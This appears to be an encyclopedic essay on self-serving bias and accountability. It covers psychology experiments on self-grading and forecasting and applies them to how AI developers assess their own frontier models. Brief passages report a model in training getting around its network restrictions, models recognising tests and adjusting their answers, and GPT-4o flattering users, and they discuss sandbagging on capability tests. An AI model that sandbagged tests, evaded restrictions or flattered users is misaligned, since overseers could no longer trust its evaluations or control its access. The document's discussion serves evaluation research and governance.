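# Self-serving bias in self-assessment and the effect of external accountability

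## What self-serving bias, accountability and developer self-assessment are

Self-serving bias is the distortion of a judgment in favour of the person or organisation making it. Self-enhancement is the form in which people rate themselves or their own work too favourably. Psychologists have studied both for decades, mostly in individuals. The problem also arises in a newer setting, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models for dangerous abilities, write up the findings and decide whether to release the models. In both settings, an obvious remedy is to make the assessor answer to someone else, but whether that works depends a good deal on what has gone wrong with the assessment.

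### The bias in individuals

Driving is the standard example of people overrating themselves. Sedikides and Gregg's review *Self-Enhancement* (2008) cites a study in which American and European students regarded themselves as above-average drivers, and an older one in which drivers hospitalized after causing accidents still thought they were no worse than anyone else. The pattern extends well beyond driving. *The better-than-average effect in comparative self-evaluation* (Zell, Strickhourser and colleagues, 2020) pooled 124 articles with more than 950,000 participants and found that people rate themselves above their average peer by 0.78 standard deviations of the difference between the two ratings. People also have a related habit of crediting themselves for their successes and blaming other people or bad luck for their failures.

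None of this proves that people rate themselves highly because they want to. They also rate themselves above average at riding a bicycle but below average at riding a unicycle, which vanity would not explain. They seem to consider how hard the task is for them and forget that others find it just as easy or hard. Sedikides and Gregg grant that such errors explain much of the bias, but not all of it. People still overrate themselves when they compare themselves with a particular person instead of a vague average, and the bias varies with how much the trait matters to them.

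When motive contributes to the bias, people need not be dishonest. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that motive acts through the strategies people use to retrieve, construct and weigh their beliefs. People hold unwelcome information to a higher standard of proof than welcome information. For example, people who get a bad medical test result spend longer on it, doubt it more and are more inclined to check it. Sedikides and Gregg note that they do not treat other people's bad results this way. Clear standards limit wishful thinking. People rate themselves above average on loosely defined traits, such as being idealistic, but much less so on well-defined ones, such as being punctual.

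### Mistaken beliefs and shaded reports

A self-assessment can be distorted when the assessor forms a belief or when they decide what to report. In the first case the assessor is sincerely mistaken, while in the second they know or suspect something worse than what they report. Tetlock and Mellers make the same distinction about intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, writing that pressure from superiors can change what analysts say they think or how they actually think.

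Suppose the true chance that a system fails is 10%. The engineer assessing it has convinced herself that the chance is 6%, and she reports 3% because her employer would like good news. Her report is seven percentage points too low, with four points due to her mistaken belief and three to shading her estimate. The table shows what might happen if she were accountable to someone, assuming that if she still shades her estimate, she lowers it by the same three points.

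| What accountability corrects | She believes | She reports | Report's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6% | 3% | 7 points |
| The report only | 6% | 6% | 4 points |
| The belief only | 10% | 7% | 3 points |
| Both | 10% | 10% | none |

A reader who sees only the published figure rise from 3% to 6% or 7% cannot tell whether the engineer has become more honest or better informed. The difference matters a lot for the system's safety, because the company will presumably act on what it believes. If the engineer honestly reports 6% but that estimate is wrong, the company will still base its decision on the wrong risk.

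Accountability can also make an estimate less accurate while appearing to improve it. If the engineer fears being blamed for a failure most of all, she may report 40%, which is far more cautious than 3% but much further from the truth. Tetlock and Mellers describe the same problem among analysts who must judge which countries are seeking nuclear weapons. Some of the evidence is ambiguous, so every analyst makes mistakes. An analyst who dreads missing a weapons programme will raise the alarm on thinner evidence. She will miss fewer programmes but accuse more innocent countries, without getting any better at telling the two groups apart. Such caution can be sensible when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. But the 40% then reflects a decision about which error is worse, and a reader who takes it as an estimate of the probability of failure will overestimate the risk.

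Researchers need to know the right answer to tell accuracy from caution. *Effects of Rater Accountability* reports an experiment in which 247 undergraduates watched videos of four fictional subordinates and rated their performance. The experimenters had set each subordinate's true score by varying the mix of good and bad conduct in the videos. Participants who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated more accurately. But they were rating other people, so they had no work of their own to defend. Also, nobody knows the true probability that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe. A single year without one does little to distinguish an annual risk of 3% from one of 10%, because it is nearly as likely under either.

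### Accountability, disclosure and verification

Accountability is the expectation of having to explain and justify a judgment to someone else, called the audience, which can be a person or a body. Tetlock and Mellers expand this definition by asking who must answer to whom for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, 2002) used a narrow version, in which people who graded their own essay expected to defend the grades. Because accountability is an expectation, it can alter a judgment before the audience reads it.

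Accountability can also make judgments worse. Tetlock and Mellers list studies in which it improved probability estimates and curbed self-enhancement, and others in which it made people more defensive and more committed to already failing courses of action. Sedikides (2018), in *On the doggedness of self-enhancement and self-protection*, called the laboratory successes mixed, difficult to implement and probably short-lived.

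A disclosure requirement obliges someone to publish or report certain information, whether or not anyone checks it. AI developers now face several. OpenAI's (2026) *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, explains how the company's practices align with a California transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Verification is an independent check of a self-assessment against evidence that its author does not control.

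Accountability, publication and outside verification can each exist without the others. An engineer who must defend an estimate to an internal committee is accountable, even if the company publishes nothing and no outsider checks. Publication without verification is also common. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI released figures on its models' progress in predicting text. The figures came from the company's internal code, and outsiders could not confirm them.

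In the invented example, a disclosure requirement alone would reveal only the 3%. An inspector who could read the engineer's notes might find the 6% and detect the shading. To get from 6% to 10%, the inspector would have to test the system again, because the company's files contain the same mistake the engineer believes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes both kinds of access, to records and to the system, in its account of the outside evaluators whom OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026.

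Accountability also varies in what the audience judges. Under what Tetlock and Mellers call outcome accountability, the audience judges whether the assessor turned out to be right, and under process accountability, whether the method was rigorous. Outcome accountability is mostly unavailable for rare disasters, which leaves process accountability. Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can become a bureaucratic ritual used mainly to deflect awkward questions from critics.

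### How an AI developer judges its own model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure in detail. The company first chooses which dangers to track: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It tracks only dangers that could cause "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In each area it sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development.

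The company next runs automated capability tests on every model that the framework covers. For each test, it decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could lead to harm, which safeguards reduce the risk and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

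OpenAI largely decides whether outsiders are involved. It commits to bringing in third-party testers if it judges that a release warrants them and when they are "available and feasible". The advisory group may ask for independent expert opinions. The company publishes its results but may summarise or redact them.

Developers both apply and revise their own safety standards. Google DeepMind also has its own thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy tied capability levels the company had defined to required safeguards, and promised a pause if the company could not put those safeguards in place. Anthropic substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August, after its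 Astra model came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks.

The written argument at the end of the process is usually a risk report or a safety case. A risk report is a developer's periodic published account of the risks its models pose and why it judges them acceptable. The interval for Anthropic's reports is three to six months, according to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

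One simple argument is that a model cannot cause a certain harm because it lacks the ability. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), anyone making this argument must consider that the model might have deliberately underperformed during testing, which researchers call sandbagging, and that later training or better tools could give it abilities it lacked when tested.

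The psychological studies above are about individuals, so applying them to a company is an analogy. In a company, the person who reports a belief may not be the person who holds it. A tester may think the risk is 10%, a committee may settle on 6% after discussion, and whoever edits the public document may give readers the impression that it is 3%, without anyone lying.

### Where judgment enters

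Some of this procedure is close to mechanical, but choosing the threshold takes judgment. OpenAI's High threshold for biology asks whether a model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Someone has to decide how much help is meaningful. This standard is of the "idealistic" sort rather than the "punctual" sort, and even a disinterested author would struggle to set it precisely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes common thresholds for all developers, reports important numerical uncertainties for cyber risk and, for biological risk, a lack of expert estimates of how much AI help adds at each stage. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version "clearly better but underspecified" and criticized it for rarely stating how sure the company must be that its safeguards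 work.

The choice of test matters just as much, because a test shows what a model did on one occasion, not everything it could do. OpenAI treats such results as a lower bound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most AI risk evaluations therefore tend to underestimate the worst case. Its example is OpenAI's reported failure in April 2025 to notice that a version of GPT-4o flattered and agreed with users to an unhealthy degree. More recently, *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Україна, relayed OpenAI's view that fixed tests cover only known risks in selected settings, and that models can recognise the tests and adjust their answers.

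A neutral tester with the same tools would lean the same way, so this is not self-serving bias. But the lean favors the result the developer wants, and the developer decides when to stop looking. If testers behave like the patients with bad medical results, they will recheck an alarming score and accept a reassuring one.

Developers also have to interpret ambiguous results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant thresholds for weapons-related knowledge, but the company could not rule out that further testing would find such evidence. Anthropic released the model under its stricter safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule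 out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Both companies resolved the doubt cautiously, which is some evidence against the view that developers always play down risk.

Finally, the writer chooses how to word the results. The results for Claude Opus 4 would support both "testing found no definitive evidence of dangerous capability" and "we cannot rule out dangerous capability". Both are true, but they leave a reader with quite different levels of worry. Through choices like this one, a report can give an impression far from what its writer believes without making a false statement.

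### Incentives on both sides

A finding of high risk can delay a developer's work and increase its computing needs. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company must halt further development when a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), reports that the company admits its safety measures slow releases. According to the same report, one halt in training and evaluation lasted 11 days, following the discovery in September that a model in training had got around its network restrictions. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors by pausing. In a lawsuit described by ITPro, the state of California alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead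 of safety. This is one party's claim, but the commercial pressure it refers to is real.

Competition can also change the standard itself, because OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do this, the company must say so publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

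Developers also have a commercial reason to show that their models are capable. In November 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber as a product, in one of the areas that its framework tracks as a danger. Customers will pay for a model that can find holes in their defences, which is much the same skill that an attacker wants, and investors have reason to back the developer whose models have the most of it. The most comfortable finding for a developer is therefore that its model is extremely capable and its safeguards are good enough, not simply that the model can do little. A self-serving error is probably most likely in the assessment of the safeguards. An alarming announcement is also weak proof of candour, because customers and investors can read a warning such as "We cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" as a sign that the model is very good.

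## Students who must defend the grades they give themselves

The most direct test of whether accountability reduces self-enhancement is a set of four experiments with psychology students at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Sedikides and colleagues asked each student to write a one-page opinion essay and then grade it. Before grading, some students learned that they would have to defend their grades to someone else. They did not know that person's opinion of their essay, so they could not adopt it as their own, as people often do when they know it. The person also had no power over them, so they had little to gain by inflating their grades.

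The researchers did not know what would happen to the grades. Students might ignore a stranger who had no power over them, inflate their grades to make a good impression, or lower them to avoid seeming boastful.

### The four experiments

In the first experiment, 77 students wrote about whether the United States should explore Mars and graded their own essays on five criteria, including style and logic. Before they graded, the experimenter told 41 of them that they would have ten minutes to justify every grade to Chris Becker, supposedly a doctoral student in logic and English composition who had won many writing and teaching awards. The other 36 were told that their grades were confidential and would go to researchers at another university. On a nine-point scale, the students who expected to meet Becker gave themselves 6.31 on average, and the others gave themselves 6.82. The difference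 is about half the step from a B-minus to a B and is at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Accountability might not have caused even that difference. Becker was a specific person, while the other group's readers were unidentified, and people overrate themselves less when they compare themselves with someone specific. In the second experiment, the experimenters therefore told all 82 students that Becker would see their essay and grades, but only half had to defend the grades, while the other half stayed anonymous. The experimenters also varied Becker's status, describing an award-winning doctoral student to some and a high-school pupil on a work-study scheme to others.

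Students who had to defend their grades averaged 7.71 on an 11-point scale, just under a B. The anonymous students averaged 9.43, between a B-plus and an A-minus. Students graded themselves lower when Becker was the expert (8.25) than when Becker was the high-school pupil (8.93), but having to defend the grades lowered them in both cases. The 1.72-point gap between students who had to defend their grades and anonymous students is by far the largest in the series. It was 1.06 points in the third experiment and 0.70 in the fourth, on the same scale. The designs don't obviously explain this variation, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

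The third experiment tested whether being identifiable matters. All 150 students wrote about exploring Saturn and graded their own work. Those who had to defend their grades to Becker by name gave themselves an average of 7.21. A second group had to defend their grades in writing, for Becker to read later, but would remain anonymous. They averaged 7.94, which was not significantly different from the 8.27 of students who did not have to defend their grades. Sedikides and colleagues conclude that accountability lowers self-grades because other people can trace the grades to the person who gave them.

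That conclusion has two weaknesses. First, many of the anonymous students do not seem to have felt accountable. Of the 49 who answered the question, 21 said they did not have to defend their grades, compared with 5 of 45 in the named group. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, and the groups still differed. Second, the named students expected a conversation while the anonymous ones expected to write, so the prospect of talking to Becker face to face may have mattered as much as having their names on the booklets.

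In the fourth experiment, some of the 115 students heard that Becker was notoriously judgmental, would evaluate every sentence and would record the impression in a notebook. Others heard that Becker was relaxed and would avoid forming any impression. Students who had to defend their grades to the judgmental Becker averaged 6.37, and those who had to defend them to the relaxed Becker averaged 7.78. The average for all students who did not have to defend their grades was 7.79. So having to defend a grade made no visible difference when the listener was not going to judge it.

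### Why the grades fall

Sedikides and colleagues propose the following explanation. A student whose name is on her grades knows that other people can trace them to her, so she expects Becker to evaluate her. This makes her apprehensive and turns her attention to herself, especially to how she falls short of her own standards. Her weaknesses as a writer then come to mind more easily, and she gives her essay a lower grade because of them.

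The third experiment supports the idea that being identifiable leads students to expect evaluation. Among those who answered a question about this, 38 of 45 students in the named group expected an evaluation, compared with 33 of 49 in the anonymous group and 21 of 44 in the unaccountable group.

It is less certain that students grade themselves lower because they are thinking about their weaknesses. In the fourth experiment, students rated from 1 to 7 how much they were thinking about their weaknesses as writers. Those with the judgmental Becker averaged 4.47, and those with the relaxed Becker averaged 3.65. However, they answered after grading their essays, so a student may have been thinking about her weaknesses because she had just given herself a C-plus.

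The attention ratings also do not follow the same pattern as the grades. Students given the judgmental description of Becker paid more attention to weaknesses, and the researchers found no significant sign that this depended on accountability. Yet the unaccountable students in this group still gave themselves 8.08. If thinking about weaknesses were enough to lower a grade, theirs should have fallen too. Sedikides and colleagues answer that attention to weaknesses is only one of the mechanisms. It is also unclear how well the descriptions of Becker worked, because students given the judgmental version were not significantly more likely to say they expected an evaluation.

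From a further experiment on this step, Sedikides and Herbst (2002), in *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?*, concluded that when people are accountable and identifiable, expecting to be evaluated reduces their self-enhancement by turning their attention to their weaknesses. This strengthens the case, although it comes from two of the same researchers.

Giving reasons can also lower students' self-ratings when they don't have to defend those ratings to anyone. In *The Why's the Limit*, Sedikides, Horton and Gregg asked students to write down why they might and might not have certain traits, such as honesty and kindness. A control group listed uses for a spoon, a brick and a briefcase. Students could keep their pages, so nobody else had to read their reasons. Those who considered positive traits then rated themselves at 12.20 out of 15, compared with 13.09 in the control group.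 In further experiments, reasons lowered self-ratings only when students wrote them down, and did so by making students less certain about themselves.

This looks more like a change of belief than a change of presentation. But the anonymous students in the essay experiment also expected to write down their reasons, and they barely lowered their grades. This may be because the trait exercise asked for reasons on both sides, while someone defending a grade mostly needs reasons in favour of it. If so, an audience that asks for the case against a self-assessment may reduce the bias more than one that asks only for a defence.

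### Modesty is not accuracy

The biggest problem with the essay experiments is that nobody else graded the essays. A student who gave herself a B-plus may have deserved it, in which case lowering it to a B would have made her less accurate. Sedikides and colleagues measured only relative self-enhancement, the difference between the grades that accountable and unaccountable students gave themselves.

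Even if students overrate themselves on average, lowering all their self-grades need not make those grades more accurate. Suppose two students each give their own essay 8 out of 10, while a perfect grader would give one a 5 and the other a 9. Their average self-grade is one point too high. If accountability then makes each of them take off a point, the first student's error falls from three points to two, but the second's rises from one to two, so the average error is still two points.

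| | Deserved grade | Self-grade before | Error before | Self-grade after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker essay | 5 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Stronger essay | 9 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Average | 7 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The average self-grade is now exactly right, but individual self-grades are still off by an average of two points. They also don't indicate which essay is better, as before.

Real self-ratings have this second problem too. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, a meta-analysis of 128 samples, found a correlation of only 0.22 between employees' ratings of their own work and their supervisors' ratings of it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* reports correlations from 0.09 to 0.63 across 22 meta-analyses that compared self-rated ability with measured performance. Subtracting a point from everyone's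 self-rating would not change these correlations, so to improve them, accountability would have to change some people's ratings more than others', and in the right direction.

Lowering all students' estimates of their own performance may help the weak students but make the strong ones less accurate. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) describes earlier experiments in which students in the bottom quarter on tests of grammar, logic and humour thought they were above the 60th percentile. Students in the top quarter placed themselves around the 70th to 75th percentile, when they were around the 87th. Critics argue that much of this pattern is a statistical artefact, since noisy estimates of very low and very high scores tend to drift towards the average.

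Ehrlinger and colleagues also asked whether poor performers can't see how badly they have done or just don't want to admit it. Poor performers remained overoptimistic even when offered incentives to judge themselves accurately. Having to defend a grade to Chris Becker is different from being offered an incentive, but a student who doesn't know enough grammar to spot her mistakes won't learn it by preparing her defense.

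The lower grades do not show whether students changed their minds or only what they reported. Sedikides and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate a student's private view from her wish to make the right impression. The third experiment suggests that students were trying to make the right impression, because those who would remain anonymous graded themselves much like those who did not have to defend anything. However, people may also think hard about their flaws only when their name is attached.

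*Examining the impact of impression management context and self-monitoring*, a thesis on self-appraisal, tried to separate self-deception from knowing exaggeration. Participants built models and rated their own performance, once when a good rating could bring a reward and once when it could not. Inflated ratings when no reward was possible would suggest self-deception, and any further inflation when one was possible would suggest knowing exaggeration. The results gave only limited support to this account.

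### Self-ratings with something to check against

Studies of employees can at least compare self-ratings with a boss's ratings. Fisher and Russ (1986), in *Self and Superior Assessment*, cite one in which 65% of lower-level supervisors rated their own performance outstanding or highly satisfactory, while their bosses rated only 23% of them that highly. Farh and Werbel (1985), in *Effects of the Purpose of the Appraisal and Expectation of Validation*, looked for ways to reduce this leniency. In a field experiment, they found that it varied with the purpose of the appraisal and with whether people believed someone might check their ratings against independent measures of performance.

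According to Fisher and Russ, Mabe and West's 1982 meta-analysis also found that people's ratings of their own ability agree better with other measures when people know that someone may compare the two. Agreement is also better when people have experience of rating themselves, compare themselves with others instead of an absolute standard, or are more intelligent. This is encouraging because closer agreement with a benchmark is better evidence of accuracy than lower ratings alone. But studies that differ in one of these conditions probably differ in other ways too, so it is hard to say how much expecting a check contributes by itself. Fisher and Russ add that agreement remains disappointingly low even when several of the conditions hold.

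*Assessing Self-Appraisal of Job Performance as an Evaluation Device* (1991) reports a study designed to create the conditions that Mabe and West had identified. It found no leniency in employees' self-ratings, which also agreed with their supervisors' ratings. The paper interprets that agreement in light of the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person influences every separate rating. The study also doesn't separate the effect of expecting a check from the effects of the other favourable conditions.

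*Variables affecting leniency, halo and validity of self-appraisal* (Fox, Caspy and Reisler, 1994) provides the clearest evidence against relying on a warning. In the study, 275 Israeli police officers rated themselves at the end of an assessment of their potential as supervisors. The researchers warned half of them that they would match the ratings with other data, but this did not reduce leniency. A different rating scale, with more positive wording and unbalanced options, did reduce leniency and brought the self-ratings closer to those of peers and supervisors.

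One reason may be that the officers had a promotion at stake. *Effects of context on the leniency, accuracy, and utility of self-appraisals* added support to earlier evidence that people rate themselves more leniently and less accurately when the rating is for a reward than when it is for feedback. The study also supported another remedy, giving people more information about how others had performed. Unlike a warning, this gives people who are honestly mistaken a way to correct their beliefs.

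The benchmark used to judge self-ratings can also be unreliable. Nelson (1985), in *Instructional Control of Leniency in Self-Appraisals*, found that non-teaching staff in public schools rated themselves less leniently when told to discuss the ratings with their supervisor. But the supervisors, who knew what the study was about, also tended to rate employees differently depending on the instructions. Nelson questioned whether supervisors' ratings were an adequate benchmark. If both sides adjust their ratings because they expect an awkward meeting, the ratings may agree more without either becoming more accurate.

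Self-reported weight can be checked against a scale. Price, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the underestimation of self-report weight*, asked 80 volunteers for their weight and weighed them a day later. The information sheet warned 39 of them that they would be weighed. On average, the volunteers understated their weight by 1.8 kilograms. The warning did not significantly reduce the error across the whole group, only among people who scored low on what the researchers call maladaptive narcissism, a tendency to be exploitative, entitled and exhibitionistic.

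Weight has a true value, so a modest person who overstates hers is wrong, and this study can measure accuracy in a way that the essay experiments could not. It still doesn't show how the warning worked. Some people may have stopped knowingly understating their weight by a kilogram or two, and others may have weighed themselves at home before answering. Price and colleagues also describe an earlier student experiment in which a similar warning did reduce the overall error, although 23% of the students still understated their weight.

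### Has anyone repeated the result?

No independent team seems to have published a direct replication of the essay experiments. The basic finding recurs across the four experiments, but all 424 participants were students at one university.

The closest test is an experiment by Collins and Stukas, which Price and colleagues summarise. Participants had to justify ratings of their own attributes to an expert. Less narcissistic people rated themselves more modestly, as expected from the essay experiments. More narcissistic people rated themselves even higher, especially on attributes that mattered to them. Self-ratings can therefore fall on average while rising among the people most inclined to overrate themselves.

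Much larger experiments on a related bias found no benefit from accountability. Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, studied people's habit of judging a wrongdoer more kindly when the wrong benefits them. In three preregistered studies with 2,239 participants, having to justify the judgment did not reduce the bias. In a separate study, the bias disappeared when participants were told what it was and how to avoid it. These participants were judging someone else, so the studies don't refute the essay experiments. Lu and colleagues suspect that accountability is especially likely to fail without outside scrutiny or consequences. That fits the fourth essay experiment, in which students lowered their grades for a judgmental Becker but not for a relaxed one.

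## Judgments justified to audiences with known and unknown views

The students in the essay experiments did not know what Chris Becker thought of their work. This makes a large difference in the theory of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied accountability since the early 1980s. Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarizes his early work and explains that he assumes people want the approval and respect of those they answer to. He also assumes that they would rather not think harder than they have to. How they seek approval depends on what they know about the audience and whether they have already taken a position.

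Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, made three predictions about people who must justify their views to an audience. People who know the audience's views and have not committed themselves to a position will move towards those views, since that takes the least work. People who do not know the audience's views cannot do this, so they will try to anticipate objections. People who have already committed themselves will spend their effort defending what they said, because backing down would make them look weak.

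### Self-criticism, conformity and defence

Tetlock published evidence of self-critical thinking in 1983. In one study, people who expected to justify their opinions to someone whose views they did not know thought about the issues in more complex ways. In another, he gave people a legal case to judge and looked for the primacy effect, the tendency to give too much weight to the evidence they see first. Those who expected to justify their judgment remembered more of the evidence, and the primacy effect disappeared. Tetlock and colleagues attribute this to a greater willingness to take in all the evidence and revise a first impression.

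The 1989 experiment tested all three predictions. The researchers asked 325 participants about affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants expected no discussion, while the rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of those expecting a conversation heard nothing about the other person's views, while others heard that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts confidentially before stating their positions, and half did so afterwards.

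Trained coders scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. A participant who wrote only that executions are barbaric would score 1. One who felt that some crimes deserve death but worried about executing the innocent would score 3. A score of 5 required some explanation of how the competing considerations were related.

| Expected listener | Complexity when thoughts came before the position | Complexity when thoughts came after the position |
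|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

The most complex thinking came from participants who wrote their thoughts first and did not know the listener's views. This is the self-critical response, but their score of 2.05 is still low on this scale, and most of them fell short of weighing two sides of an issue against each other.

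Participants who knew the listener's views and wrote down their thoughts before stating their positions tended to conform. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, they averaged 5.49 when they expected a liberal listener, 4.37 when they expected a conservative, and 4.80 when they expected no listener. Among participants who stated their positions straight away, the listener's views made no significant difference. The researchers had expected people to conform whether or not they had time to think, because they thought conformity would be a reflex.

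Tetlock and colleagues conclude that conformity took some thought, because participants first had to imagine how the listener saw the issue. The confidential notes fit this conclusion, since participants expecting a liberal listener wrote more liberal thoughts and fewer conservative ones than those expecting no audience. When the researchers adjusted for the content of the notes, the shift in stated positions shrank but did not vanish. The audience therefore seems to have changed what people were prepared to say as well as what they thought. The change in thinking may not last. In an interview with Beck, published as *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's view and move back once it has gone.

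The right-hand column of the table shows the defensive response. Participants who stated a position and then wrote down their thoughts produced simpler, more one-sided notes if they expected to justify themselves. Those who expected no discussion did not, so taking a position narrowed people's thinking only when they also expected to answer for it. All the accountable participants knew about the discussion before they took a position, so advance warning did not protect them when they had to declare a view before thinking it through.

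In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, which Tetlock and colleagues summarise, decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board of directors. A board might well expect its scepticism to make this less likely.

The 1989 experiment measured how people thought, not whether they were right, because there is no correct opinion on the death penalty. Evidence on accuracy comes from studies such as the legal study, and from an experiment by Tetlock and Kim in which accountability made people less overconfident when predicting how others would behave.

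### Six conditions for better judgment

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when accountability reduces bias, leaves it alone or makes it worse. They found that people are most likely to think self-critically under six conditions:

1. They learn that they will have to account for their judgment before they form it. Afterwards, they put most of their effort into defending it.
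2. They do not know the audience's views. If they did, they could simply agree.
3. The audience wants an accurate answer. People supply what the audience rewards, and an audience that rewarded amusing explanations would get jokes.
4. The audience cares about how they reached the judgment more than about a particular result. They can then admit to doubts or change course without having failed.
5. The audience is reasonably well informed. People have to prepare for the objections of someone who knows the subject, whereas a plausible story may satisfy someone who does not.
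6. The audience has a legitimate reason to ask. People who feel that an illegitimate audience is trying to influence them may assert their views more forcefully or stop making an effort.

These conditions are demanding, and Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. People who assess their own work find condition 1 particularly hard to meet. The students grading their own essays had not yet settled on grades, but they had already written the essays and presumably thought them decent. An AI developer that sends outsiders a finished risk report is asking for criticism of a position it has already taken. Evaluators who work inside the company may be able to ask questions earlier.

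Even if all six conditions hold, thinking harder does not supply missing knowledge, and it can make some errors worse. Tetlock and Mellers cite an experiment in which accountable people were more easily distracted by barely relevant information. People who expect to be questioned may be reluctant to ignore any information, even when they should.

The search for a defensible answer can also mislead people. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014), people under pressure to justify their procedures can fall for the decoy effect, in which one of two options becomes more attractive when a third, plainly worse than that option, is added. The decoy adds no information about which of the original two is better, but it offers an easy reason for choosing one of them, which is presumably why it sways people who need a reason.

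### Answering for the method or for the result

Condition 4 favours process accountability (answering for the method) over outcome accountability (answering for the result). Much of the early laboratory research supports this preference. According to Patil and colleagues, Simonson and Staw (1992) found that process accountability made people less inclined to let what they had already spent keep them on a failing course. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that process accountability produced better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events people call 70% likely happen closer to 70% of the time.

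One explanation is that outcome accountability adds stress but no guidance on how to do better. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. Process accountability directs people's attention to their method and reassures them that using a sound one will keep them safe even if they are unlucky.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these experiments compared process and outcome accountability fairly. Participants who answered for their process usually expected an interview about their reasoning, which may have made them feel respected. Those who answered for outcomes were sometimes only promised a bonus for being right. The experimenters also rarely said what they considered a good process, so participants had to find a method they could defend against almost any objection.

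Organisations usually set out their preferred methods in manuals and approved procedures, and employees can follow these whether or not the procedures work. In effect, condition 2 applies to the audience's views about method as well as its views about the answer. An AI developer that shows it has followed its own published framework is meeting a standard that it wrote and therefore knows in full.

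### A ten-month forecasting tournament

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of accountability over a much longer period than a laboratory session. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and update their forecasts until each question closed.

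The researchers taught all of these forecasters the same guidelines, which included looking up how often similar events had happened, and then randomly assigned them to be judged in different ways. Outcome-accountable forecasters answered only for their accuracy, process-accountable forecasters only for their method, and a hybrid group equally for both.

Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in three earlier years of the tournament, such as updating often and reading relevant news. The other half came from people outside the competition, who rated how useful the forecasters' written reasoning was and how well it applied the training.

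Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who says 50% on every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. With forecasts averaged within each group, the outcome accountability group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process accountability group 0.33. On yes-or-no questions, the difference between the outcome and process groups is roughly that between giving the right answer a 63% chance and a 59% chance. The gap is modest, but it runs against the laboratory results.

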